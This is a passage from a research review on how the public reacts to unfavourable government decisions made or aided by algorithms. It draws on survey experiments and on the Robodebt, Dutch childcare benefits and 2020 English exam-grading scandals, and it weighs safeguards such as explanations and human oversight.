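| Acceptance of and satisfaction with the decision | −0.35 | no detectable difference |

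Respondents rated the algorithm acting alone below the politicians on every measure, although politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens any influence. When politicians had the final say, only the rating for citizens' influence was still lower. People were less satisfied with an identical budget when an algorithm had set it alone. The seminar experiment found no such difference between decision-makers. A budget is a choice about political priorities, whereas people may see matching students to topics as a sorting problem that software can handle.

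Starke and Lünich did not tell respondents that a programme they relied on would shrink, so their experiment shows how people rate an arrangement in general rather than how they react to a loss. The panel members were also unpaid volunteers, and 59% had a university-level education, so the results may not apply to the German public.

The same group later ran a similar study on a more representative sample. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in July and August 2022 about where to build wind turbines. In one arrangement, a citizens' council chose the areas. In the other, an AI system proposed them, partly using data about local acceptance. A regional authority gave the final approval in both. Respondents rated citizens' chance to influence the decision 0.23 points higher out of 5 with the citizens' council. Their ratings of fairness,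 likely success and satisfaction with the decision did not differ detectably between the two arrangements.

Comparing the AI system with a citizens' council probably exaggerated the system's disadvantage on influence, because German planners do not routinely use such councils. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the gap might be smaller if the system were compared with an ordinary planning process. They also expected that describing energy as a matter of national security might change how people saw the AI system, but it made no detectable difference. They published the results this year but collected the data in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so opinions of AI may have changed since.

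Lünich and colleagues did not assign anyone a loss either, but some respondents must have disliked the decision, since they disliked wind turbines. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of enthusiasm for wind power was associated with 0.88 more points of acceptance of and satisfaction with the decision, compared with only 0.10 for each extra point of trust in politicians. Esaiasson and colleagues would predict that views on wind power mattered more than trust. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because enthusiasm for wind power was a pre-existing attitude, not an outcome that the researchers varied.

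### Has anyone tested for buffering?

These studies make it fairly clear that people react badly to losing and that they object much less to an algorithm when a human has the final say. They don't show whether prior goodwill towards an institution softens the loss as much when AI is involved. To test that, researchers would have to vary both the outcome and the use of AI, and measure goodwill beforehand. No study in the table does all three.

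| Study | Outcome varied? | Human compared with AI? | Goodwill measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues | Yes, at random | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, at random | No | No |
| Starke and Lünich | No | Yes | No |
| Esch and colleagues | Rated by students afterwards | Yes | No |
| Lünich and colleagues | No | Yes | Trust in politicians and in AI |

The wind-power study comes closest to testing the effect of goodwill. Lünich and colleagues found that trust in AI was more closely related to ratings of fairness and satisfaction when the AI system had proposed the sites. That is unsurprising, and it concerns trust in a technology, whereas buffering depends on goodwill towards the institution that uses it. They did not test whether trust in politicians made opponents of wind power more willing to accept turbines, or whether the AI system weakened such an effect.

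Testing whether the AI system weakened the buffering effect of trust might not have revealed much. The margin of error for the difference in satisfaction between the two arrangements was about 0.11 points on a five-point scale. If the researchers had divided respondents evenly into supporters and opponents of wind power, and again into people with high and low trust, the margin for a change in buffering would have been about four times as wide, or 0.45 points. The AI system would have had to weaken the buffer by nearly half a point before they could be confident of seeing it.

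Wang and colleagues could easily have run a simpler test by asking workers, before announcing the results, whether the site should have the right to decide who gets its qualifications. Suppose that failing lowered fairness ratings by 1.39 points among workers with little goodwill and by half as much, 0.69, among an equal number with a lot of it. The average fall would be the 1.04 points they observed. Goodwill would have reduced the fall by about 0.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.44, so they would probably have detected the effect. The test would have shown whether goodwill can soften reactions to an algorithm's decision at all, though not whether it would soften reactions to a human's decision more.

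Experiments on public services also tend to report averages. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits that mixed human and AI work. They did not vary whether an applicant got the permit. They tested whether reactions differed with people's knowledge of AI and readiness to adopt new technology, neither of which measures goodwill towards the Home Office or a local council. In Finland, *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments about child protection with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Openness about the algorithm and discretion for human officials both raised perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among the administrators. People who work in the state may value these features more, or they may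 trust the state more. A test of whether trust buffers reactions to unfavourable decisions would have to separate these explanations.

An average effect cannot show whether AI puts everyone off a little or puts off only the people who used to trust the agency.

### Why one question about legitimacy is not enough

Researchers often ask a single question, such as whether a decision is legitimate or acceptable, or combine a few such questions into one score. Someone who has just lost can give a low answer because she dislikes the result, because she no longer thinks the institution should decide such things, or both. Goodwill would matter when she dislikes the result but still thinks the institution should make such decisions.

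In the wind-power study, accepting a decision was hard to separate from agreeing with it. Lünich and colleagues measured satisfaction with the decision by asking whether people accepted it, agreed with it and were satisfied with it. A loyal loser would accept a decision while disagreeing with it, but the answers to the three questions moved closely together. The scale's reliability score of 0.947 implies an average correlation of about 0.86 between them, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Respondents seem to have taken "I accept the decision" to mean much the same as "I like it", so the acceptance question captured mostly specific support. The overlap might be smaller among people who have lost something they care about, because they have more reason to distinguish accepting a decision from liking it.

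A question that mixes two attitudes can hide how people feel about each one. As an invented example, suppose people answer a question about a decision's legitimacy by averaging two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much they like the decision and one for how far they accept the agency's right to make it.

| | Liking the decision | Accepting the agency's right to decide | Legitimacy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
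| Before the refusal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After, if goodwill holds | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| After, if goodwill fails | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The legitimacy rating falls by 20 points in both cases. In the first case the agency has disappointed someone who still accepts its authority, while in the second it has begun to lose that authority. Researchers with data from only the last column could not tell the two cases apart, however many people took part in the experiment.

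Evidence from workplaces suggests that specific and diffuse support respond differently to bad news. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which the favourability of outcomes explained 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task but only 7% in their commitment to the organisation. Task satisfaction resembles specific support, and commitment roughly resembles diffuse support. Employees are in a different position from claimants, but if the pattern holds for public agencies, a survey question that mixes the two kinds of support would overstate how much goodwill an unwelcome decision destroys.

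When a decision involves AI, a survey answer may also reflect what the respondent thinks of the AI. Horvath and colleagues define acceptance as agreement that using AI is appropriate for the service, which is an opinion about a tool. A respondent might give a low score because she respects the council and thinks its officials should do the work themselves.

Asking separate questions would avoid most of this confusion. Researchers could ask about the agency's right to decide before and after the result, and afterwards also ask whether people agree with the decision, whether they object to the software and what they would do next. The answers would still need careful interpretation. Someone who says she will appeal has not accepted the decision, but she is asking the state to correct it through its own procedures, while someone who stops reporting her income may no longer accept the state's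 right to decide.

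## Do AI failures damage trust in the rest of government?

When an agency's software wrongly stops a claimant's payment, anyone who reads about the case learns that the agency makes such mistakes. The loss of trust could stop at that agency, or it could spread to other agencies that use software or to the state as a whole. Experiments have mostly tested whether it spreads to other users of software.

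### How one system's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports thirteen preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, of how people react to news of government errors. The title refers to the finding that people generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise one person's failure to other people.

One study used the real case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set the hours, and hers were cut to 32 without explanation. The study gave 205 workers on Mechanical Turk a news article about her. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, while others read the same article with the word "person" in place of "algorithm". The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an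 algorithm used by Kentucky would also get disability benefits wrong, and the second group rated a person employed by Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. This gap is modest. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one judging the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

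Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as more alike than human officials, much as they tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as similar to one another. On that view, a bad algorithm in Arkansas is good evidence about algorithms in Kentucky, while a careless official is weak evidence about other officials. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of human officials at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. Scores on a sixteen-question quiz about AI made no difference. The inference from one algorithm to another is often a poor one, because agencies buy their systems from different contractors or build their own.

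If this explanation is right, people should stop generalising once they learn that algorithms differ. In another study, some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. Participants who did not read this expected more errors from another state's algorithm than from its human official, by 0.89 points. Among those who did, the gap was 0.19 points, small enough to be chance. This result also counts against the idea that people simply think algorithms are worse, because learning that algorithms differ gives no reason to think they are better.

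Human oversight removed the effect too. After reading that Michigan's algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits, people rated the errors they expected from a similar algorithm in Ohio at 5.39. If an Ohio official would make the final decision, the rating was 4.30, about the same as for a human working alone (4.60). This suggests that an agency can protect itself from another agency's scandal by keeping officials in charge. But the failed Michigan system had no such official, so the finding does not show that people would forgive an agency whose own officials had approved the software's mistakes. Transference appeared only among people who were relatively uncomfortable with technology.

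Longoni and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits if they needed them. People who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply in a state that used an algorithm than people who had read about a human's failure were to apply in a state that used a human official. In a study with 200 participants, the failure was a Pennsylvania police department's error in monitoring child abuse. Trust in a Rhode Island police department that did the same work averaged 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

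That last gap is large, but the error may not have caused most of it. Expected mistakes accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.5 points, and nobody in the study rated the Rhode Island department without first reading about a failure. People may dislike police using an algorithm to detect child abuse even if they have never heard of one going wrong. The other studies also compared an algorithm's failure with a person's, so they cannot show how much either kind of failure reduces trust.

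They also did not ask about an agency that uses no software. On this evidence, an AI failure damages trust in other agencies that use the technology, but a claimant might think no worse of a tax office that does everything by hand. Expecting errors is also closer to low specific support than to a loss of diffuse support.

Experiments outside government suggest that one AI's misconduct can damage opinions of AI in general more than one person's misconduct damages opinions of people in general. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. When the assistant was unnamed, participants thought worse of other assistants of the same type, and the effect was about as strong for humans as for chatbots. When the assistant had a name and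 participants judged AIs or humans in general, the misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs but not of humans. If the public thinks of a failed benefits system as "AI" rather than as one agency's software, the damage may spread further.

### Do officials who use an algorithm escape blame?

Some lawyers and ethicists worry that algorithms let officials deflect blame, because a judge who follows a risk score can point to it if something goes wrong and a judge who overrides it cannot. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way.

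In one study, two American samples totalling 2,765 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison. Compared with a judge who decided alone, people blamed the judge 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm and about 6 points more for overriding it. People also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge.

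The algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Ozer and colleagues caution that the increases in blame were small and did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. In a third sample, of 1,423 people, the increases were smaller and could have been due to chance. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects, so people may treat an algorithm much like any other expert adviser.

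In the third sample, when the judge overrode the algorithm, people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than people who trusted experts least. This resembles a test of whether goodwill affects reactions to a bad decision, but the researchers measured trust in experts, not goodwill towards courts. The judge's decision was also too lenient, and it led to a stranger's death. Mistakes in benefit cases usually harm the claimant, and people may judge them differently.

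Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether agencies escape blame. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, and more responsible if the body had developed the algorithm itself. In an experiment by Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. The difference might reflect the countries or the kinds of error, since people may find discrimination harder to excuse than a miscalculation. Both experiments measured blame for particular outcomes, which is part of specific support.

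### What Robodebt did

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared what welfare recipients had told Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their annual income in tax records. According to The Independent, the system averaged the annual figure to calculate what people should have received each fortnight, which produced false debts for people with irregular hours.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$33,800 averages A$1,300 over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that claimants lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$300 a fortnight. The system would assume she had earned A$1,300 a fortnight while on benefits, which would reduce her entitlement to nothing. It would then calculate that she owed A$6,500, although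 she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

Before the scheme, officials investigated such discrepancies and checked employers' records before demanding money. Under Robodebt, the department treated the computer's figure as correct unless the recipient could prove it wrong. A Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

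For years, complaints and appeals failed to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members had rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, said the scheme had already attracted heavy criticism by the end of 2016 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

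Robodebt did not use machine learning, and in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun remarks that it was "not technically an AI system". Officials chose the formula, and a clerk with a calculator would have reached the same wrong answer. The case can therefore show how people react when an agency removes human checks and trusts a computer's output, which could equally happen with AI, but not how they react when a system learns a harmful pattern that nobody chose and few people can explain. The nickname "Robodebt" also suggests that many Australians saw the scheme's failure as a machine's mistake, and Longoni and colleagues' participants judged systems they knew only as "an algorithm".

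### Trust in Australia before and after Robodebt

The first national survey of trust in Australian public services took place in March 2019, after Robodebt had begun, so there is no baseline from before the scheme. APS Reform's *The Citizen Experience Survey Baseline Report 2019* (2019) covers about 5,100 people, and each of the next four surveys covered about 2,500. Together, the surveys do span the end of the scheme. The table shows the share of people who at least somewhat agreed that they could trust Australian public services. The figures come from the Australian Public Service Commission's *2019-2020 Citizen Experience Results Summary* and, for February 2020, The Conversation.

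| Survey | Trust | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 59% | Robodebt in operation |
| June 2019 | 57% | Robodebt in operation |
| November 2019 | 56% | Government stopped using averaged income alone |
| February 2020 | 57% | After a summer of severe bushfires |
| June 2020 | 65% | Early pandemic, just after the government promised refunds |

Trust hardly changed between November and February. With samples this size, a difference of less than about 2.7 points could easily be chance. The clearest sign of a decline is a three-point fall between March and November 2019, which is barely more than sampling error. Trust was much higher in June 2020, within weeks of the government promising to repay the debts. The pandemic probably caused the rise. Other surveys found rising confidence in institutions in the same months.

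A national survey was also unlikely to detect a loss of trust among the victims. Australia had roughly 20 million adults in 2019, so the 433,000 people with false debts were about 2% of them. If these people had trusted public services at the same rate as everyone else and all of them had then lost that trust, the national figure would have fallen by only about 1.3 percentage points. A larger fall would have required other Australians to lose trust because of what happened to the victims, and the data show no clear sign that they did.

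Confidence in the government, by contrast, fell by 10.9 points between October 2019 and January 2020, according to an Australian National University survey reported by The Canberra Times. This fall is hard to attribute to the end of Robodebt because the bushfires came in the same months, and the newspaper blamed Prime Minister Scott Morrison's response to them, including his holiday in Hawaii. Later changes are also hard to attribute to Robodebt. Roy Morgan, a polling company, found that distrust of government rose sharply in late 2021, and linked this to allegations of sexual assault in Parliament.

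The Royal Commission's hearings, held between October 2022 and March 2023, gave the public a second chance to react to Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2023) found that trust was 61% between July 2022 and June 2023, the same as a year earlier. Months of evidence about unlawful debts and suicides had no visible effect on the average. By contrast, support for the US Supreme Court fell after Dobbs. One likely reason for the difference is that Dobbs concerned a right that millions of people thought of as their own, while Robodebt mostly harmed poor people with little public voice.

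Centrelink had one of the lowest ratings of the seventeen services in that survey, with trust and satisfaction both at 63%. It would be wrong to blame Robodebt for the whole difference, because Centrelink deals mostly with people who are having a hard time, and satisfaction with life and trust in other people predicted trust in public services much better than income or education did. There is also no rating from before 2015 to compare it with.

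The victims may still have lost trust, even though the averages do not show it. The Senate committee concluded that the scheme had undermined people's willingness to engage with government services, which fits Longoni and colleagues' finding that an algorithm's failure made people less willing to apply. But this may have little effect on the number of claimants. In the 2023 survey, 73% of people who distrusted public services had used them in the past year, compared with 72% of people who trusted them. People who cannot pay their rent may have to apply to an agency they no longer trust, so usage figures are a poor measure of trust, especially for benefits.

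### Why Australians' trust may have held up

Some of the blame fell on politicians. The government that took office in 2022 set up the Royal Commission and spoke of the "former Liberal Government's" scheme. A change of government lets angry citizens blame the former government instead of the agency. A commission that exposes an unlawful scheme can also be evidence that the state corrects its errors. None of the surveys tests either explanation.

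International figures also show no lasting collapse in trust. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 51% of Australians had high or moderately high trust in public institutions in 2025, up from 38% in 2021, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*. Australians also scored above the OECD average on six measures of confidence in government use of AI. If Robodebt had permanently damaged Australians' trust in government software, their confidence should be lower than elsewhere. This is weak evidence against lasting transference, because nobody knows how confident they would have been without the scandal.

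Trust in some public services also rose as people's own experiences of them improved. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) reports overall trust of 62% in the year to June 2025, up four points from a year earlier. Centrelink was one of five agencies whose trust or satisfaction ratings rose by more than five points. People whose trust had risen mentioned shorter waits, better digital services and helpful staff. One woman said she had had a bad time with Centrelink but found it easier once she could use the online portal. These are mostly reasons for specific support, and the portal is a form of automation. The survey's method changed in 2024, so its recent figures can't be compared with those from 2019 or 2023.

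More recent polls point the other way. In June 2026 a court approved the last big compensation settlement, bringing the scheme's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). A month later, InDaily Qld's *Trust among Australians drops to decade's lowest point* (2026) reported on an Australian National University poll of more than 3,500 adults. Nicholas Biddle, the professor who presented the findings, blamed the economy and public policy. Support for democracy as a system had risen from 66.9% to 72% in about a year, so Australians seemed unhappy with how their democracy was performing but not opposed to democracy itself.

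The Australian Public Service Commission (2026) also found in June that trust had fallen for every institution it asked about, and most of all for the Australian Electoral Commission, which had nothing to do with Robodebt. If researchers tracked only the agency responsible for a scandal, they could easily mistake a general decline like this for an effect of the scandal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

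The Dutch case did involve machine learning. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare allowance applications by risk, and officials checked the riskiest ones. One of the model's features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials were not told why the model had flagged a family.

The model was only one cause of these families' ruin. Officials often reclaimed a full year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and courts accepted this harsh reading of the law until 2019. Many families first came under suspicion because investigators were targeting whole childcare agencies. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The authorities have since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. The scandal is evidence about AI-assisted decisions because officials remained responsible,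 but the public was reacting to both discriminatory software and an unforgiving policy.

Journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyers spent years bringing the scandal to light. The tax administration stopped using the model in 2020, the same year the Dutch data protection authority found its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. Rutte's party still won the most seats in the March 2021 election.

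Trust in the Dutch lower house of parliament fell from just over 50% in 2020 to about 25% by 2022, according to an annual survey by Statistics Netherlands. The scandal may well have contributed, but the 2020 figure came from early in the pandemic, when trust in institutions rose in many countries. The scandal had already forced a junior minister to resign in December 2019, so it did not prevent that rise. The next two years also brought coronavirus restrictions, the longest coalition talks in Dutch history and a jump in energy prices.

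The Dutch survey also omits the most relevant agency, the benefits office. It asks about judges, the police and civil servants in general, so it can't show whether people lost trust in the agency that used the model or whether parents in other towns became wary of different agencies' software. A fall in trust in parliament is weak evidence of either, because voters can distrust politicians and still accept the tax office's decisions.

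### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on its earlier results, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade in the subject was unlikely to get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools. The model was much more elaborate than Robodebt's averaging, but it was a fixed procedure that did not learn for itself.

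When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of grades, or around 280,000, were lower than their teachers' estimates. Some pupils lost their university places, which depend on A-level grades. Protests began at once, and four days later the government let pupils have their teachers' grades if these were higher. Robodebt continued for about three years after public criticism became heavy. Its victims had received letters one at a time, whereas the exam model harmed pupils across the country on the same morning, in a way they could compare, and many of their parents were used to complaining.

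It is harder to say how many pupils the model treated wrongly. Teachers' grades were generous on average. Once they counted, about 38% of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Many of the lowered grades may therefore have been close to what pupils would have got in an exam, but nobody can know which ones because the pupils never sat the exams. Longoni and colleagues described only clear mistakes, so their work doesn't show how people respond when a decision may or may not be wrong. In this case, the public treated the model as wrong about individuals even though it might have been right on average.

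The government's attempt to blame the software was a real case of what Ozer and colleagues studied. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Ofqual's head resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary kept his for another year. It is unclear from this episode whether blaming the algorithm worked on voters, but it did not save the two officials' jobs.

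Surveys cannot isolate the grading model's effect on trust. Ofqual regularly asks pupils, teachers and the public about the qualifications it regulates, but in 2021 the government cancelled exams again and teachers awarded the grades, so any change in confidence could reflect unease about teachers' grades as much as memories of the model. Confidence in the government was already falling, too. Researchers at University College London recorded a drop in England in late May 2020, after news that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had travelled across the country during lockdown. I know of no survey that followed the same pupils before and after results day, although they had the strongest reason to change their minds.

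### Which institutions kept their software

All three governments dropped the system that had caused the outcry, but none gave up automation. Australia's Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way for people to seek review, and a body to monitor such decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The Dutch tax administration abandoned its risk model, and the Dutch government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. When exams returned in England in 2022, exam boards went back to using statistical predictions when setting grade boundaries, as they had for years before the pandemic. Those predictions adjust the results of a whole year group and do not override a teacher's judgement of one pupil, which may be why they cause far less anger.

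Australia's reforms did not prevent another failure. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on a largely automated system that cancels payments to jobseekers who miss their obligations. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system cancelled the payments of 964 people without officials considering their circumstances, although a change in the law required officials to do so. This was far fewer people than Robodebt affected, but some of the cancellations came after the Royal Commission published its findings.

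A second failure at the same agency would test for lost goodwill better than a first. If goodwill recovers only slowly, as in the model of repeated court losses, people who remember Robodebt should react more strongly to the later cancellations than people who don't. Researchers could test this by asking welfare recipients about both events and Centrelink's right to decide, then following the same people over time. The 2025 trust survey can't show the effect of the Ombudsman's report because it ended in June, two months before the report came out, and the fall in trust in June 2026 affected every institution.

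## Which safeguards make people more willing to accept an unfavourable decision?

An agency has to refuse some claims, but it can choose what to tell the people it refuses, whether an official checks the software's work and how people can object. In most experiments on these safeguards, participants rate how fair, trustworthy or legitimate a single decision seems, so the results reflect specific support more than goodwill.

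### Explaining the decision

A claimant who learns why she lost can check whether the reasons fit her case. She may also take the explanation as a sign of respect, which in Tyler's account of procedural justice matters even to people who still think the decision was wrong.

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with AI assistance. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without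 an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These effects are large, but they moved people only from distrust to roughly neutral. The midpoint of each scale is 4, so even people who got an explanation leaned slightly towards appealing. Whether fewer appeals is good depends partly on how many of the rulings are wrong. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. That share is less certain than the effect on trust, because they varied the explanations and not the feeling of respect. People who trusted the process for some other reason may also have reported feeling more respected.

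The press release mentions no group that lost before a human judge working without AI. The experiment therefore can't show that explanations make up for the use of AI, because people who lose before such a judge might value explanations just as much. Everyone in the study lost, so it also can't show whether an explanation narrows the gap between winners and losers.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, included the missing comparison with human decisions. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three applications: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's application for a master's course. Each participant then read the authority's decision letter, which either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

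The researchers also varied the reasons in the letter. Some letters gave none, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some set out the general rule without applying it to the case. The most specific letters explained the individual result, either causally (none of the mother's chosen daycare centres had a free place) or counterfactually (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away).

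Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of how much each kind of reason added to the average rating, compared with giving no reasons, and how much higher human decisions still scored than automated ones.

| Reasons in the letter | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining human lead |
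|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Giving specific reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions, closing about two-thirds of the gap between them. But human decisions also gained about 0.8 points, so most of the benefit of a good explanation does not depend on whether AI made the decision. If the same holds for courts, much of the improvement in the Dublin experiment would also have appeared with a human judge.

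The second row of the table shows that decisions seemed fairer when the letter said the authority had followed the regulations, even though this tells applicants nothing new, since every authority is supposed to do that. An agency could therefore improve its ratings without giving people anything they could use to spot a mistake. For the master's course, this statement raised ratings by 0.51 points, while giving the actual admission rule raised them by only 0.17. That rule was much longer than the rules in the other two cases, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that its length may have put people off. They cite earlier research in which long or complicated explanations reduced trust in automated decisions.

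Henning and Langenbach point out that some countries, including Germany, allow exceptions to the duty to give reasons when an administrative decision is automated. Their own results suggest that this is backwards, at least for perceived fairness, because automated decisions gained the most from specific reasons.

An explanation may also affect how people see the official who uses the software. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in a 2023 experiment with two hypothetical cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection did. Some of the extra trust extended to the official, although the effects differed between the two cases. Trusting the official is slightly closer to trusting the institution than trusting the software is, but people can trust the official handling one case without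 accepting the agency's right to decide.

Fairness ratings also overstate how much a safeguard would increase acceptance. In the Swedish experiment with rail and bus travellers, each extra point of perceived fairness went with about 0.38 extra points of acceptance. At that rate, the 1.21-point gain from a causal explanation would raise acceptance by:

$$1.21 \times 0.378 \approx 0.46$$

In the same experiment, losing lowered acceptance by about 2.4 points, so a good explanation would offset roughly a fifth of the loss. This estimate is rough because the Swedish figure comes from a policy on religious symbols, and people who lose their own case may respond differently. The Dublin results suggest a somewhat stronger link between opinions and intentions, since a 1.4-point rise in confidence came with a fall of 0.8 to 0.9 points in the intention to appeal. Even with that stronger link, an explanation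 would offset only about a third of the loss.

### Keeping a person in charge

A human reviewer can catch errors, notice unusual facts and take responsibility for the result. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, tested how much having a human reviewer affects legitimacy. In their vignette experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk each rated thirty short invented cases about road repairs, school funding, police patrols, public health care or parole, with details varied at random. In one survey, 305 workers rated decisions by officials, and in the other, 294 rated decisions by a computer program.

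Each case gave the share of decisions that had turned out to be wrong, from 10% to 50%. Cases decided by the program also specified whether the agency had hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program made it, or done neither. Respondents rated their agreement that "this decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100.

| Who made the decision | Average rating |
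|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Program, with citizens notified | −3.86 |
| Program, with neither | −26.39 |
| Officials | −8.72 |

Only the program with human oversight was rated above zero. Oversight made the most difference where mistakes do the most harm. Compared with notice alone, it raised ratings by about 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health care, but by only 2 for road repairs, which could be chance. Waldman and Martin had expected oversight to reassure people less when decisions were more important.

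The cases decided by officials mentioned no safeguard, so the results don't show that people prefer an overseen program to an official. A fairer test would have included officials whose work a colleague reviewed. The sample also wasn't representative, since about two in five respondents were aged 25 to 34.

The experiment shows how oversight can offset the effect of errors on a program's rating. In one analysis, each rise of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered the rating by 10.80 points, while oversight raised it by 11.08 points more than notice did. Respondents would therefore rate a program with oversight that got 30% of its decisions wrong about as highly as one with only notice that got 20% wrong. The 30% would be errors that remained despite the oversight. If the public reacts in the same way, an agency could hire a reviewer and become less accurate without losing perceived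 legitimacy, although more people would receive wrong decisions.

Respondents penalised officials more than programs for mistakes, lowering their ratings of officials' decisions by 14.84 points for each ten-point rise in the error rate. On a straight line through the officials' average, their decisions would score about 21 with 10% errors and −38 with 50%, while the program's decisions averaged 18 and −26. Respondents therefore rated officials and programs almost equally when the error rate was low, but rated officials lower when it was high. This does not contradict Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure, because someone can be fairly forgiving of one program's errors and still expect other programs to make them.

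How much a human reviewer does may matter more than whether one is present. *Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared four arrangements, from decisions by people alone to decisions by machines alone, in settings including predictive policing, where police use forecasts to decide where to look for crime. People rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. How accurate they expected each arrangement to be partly explained these ratings.

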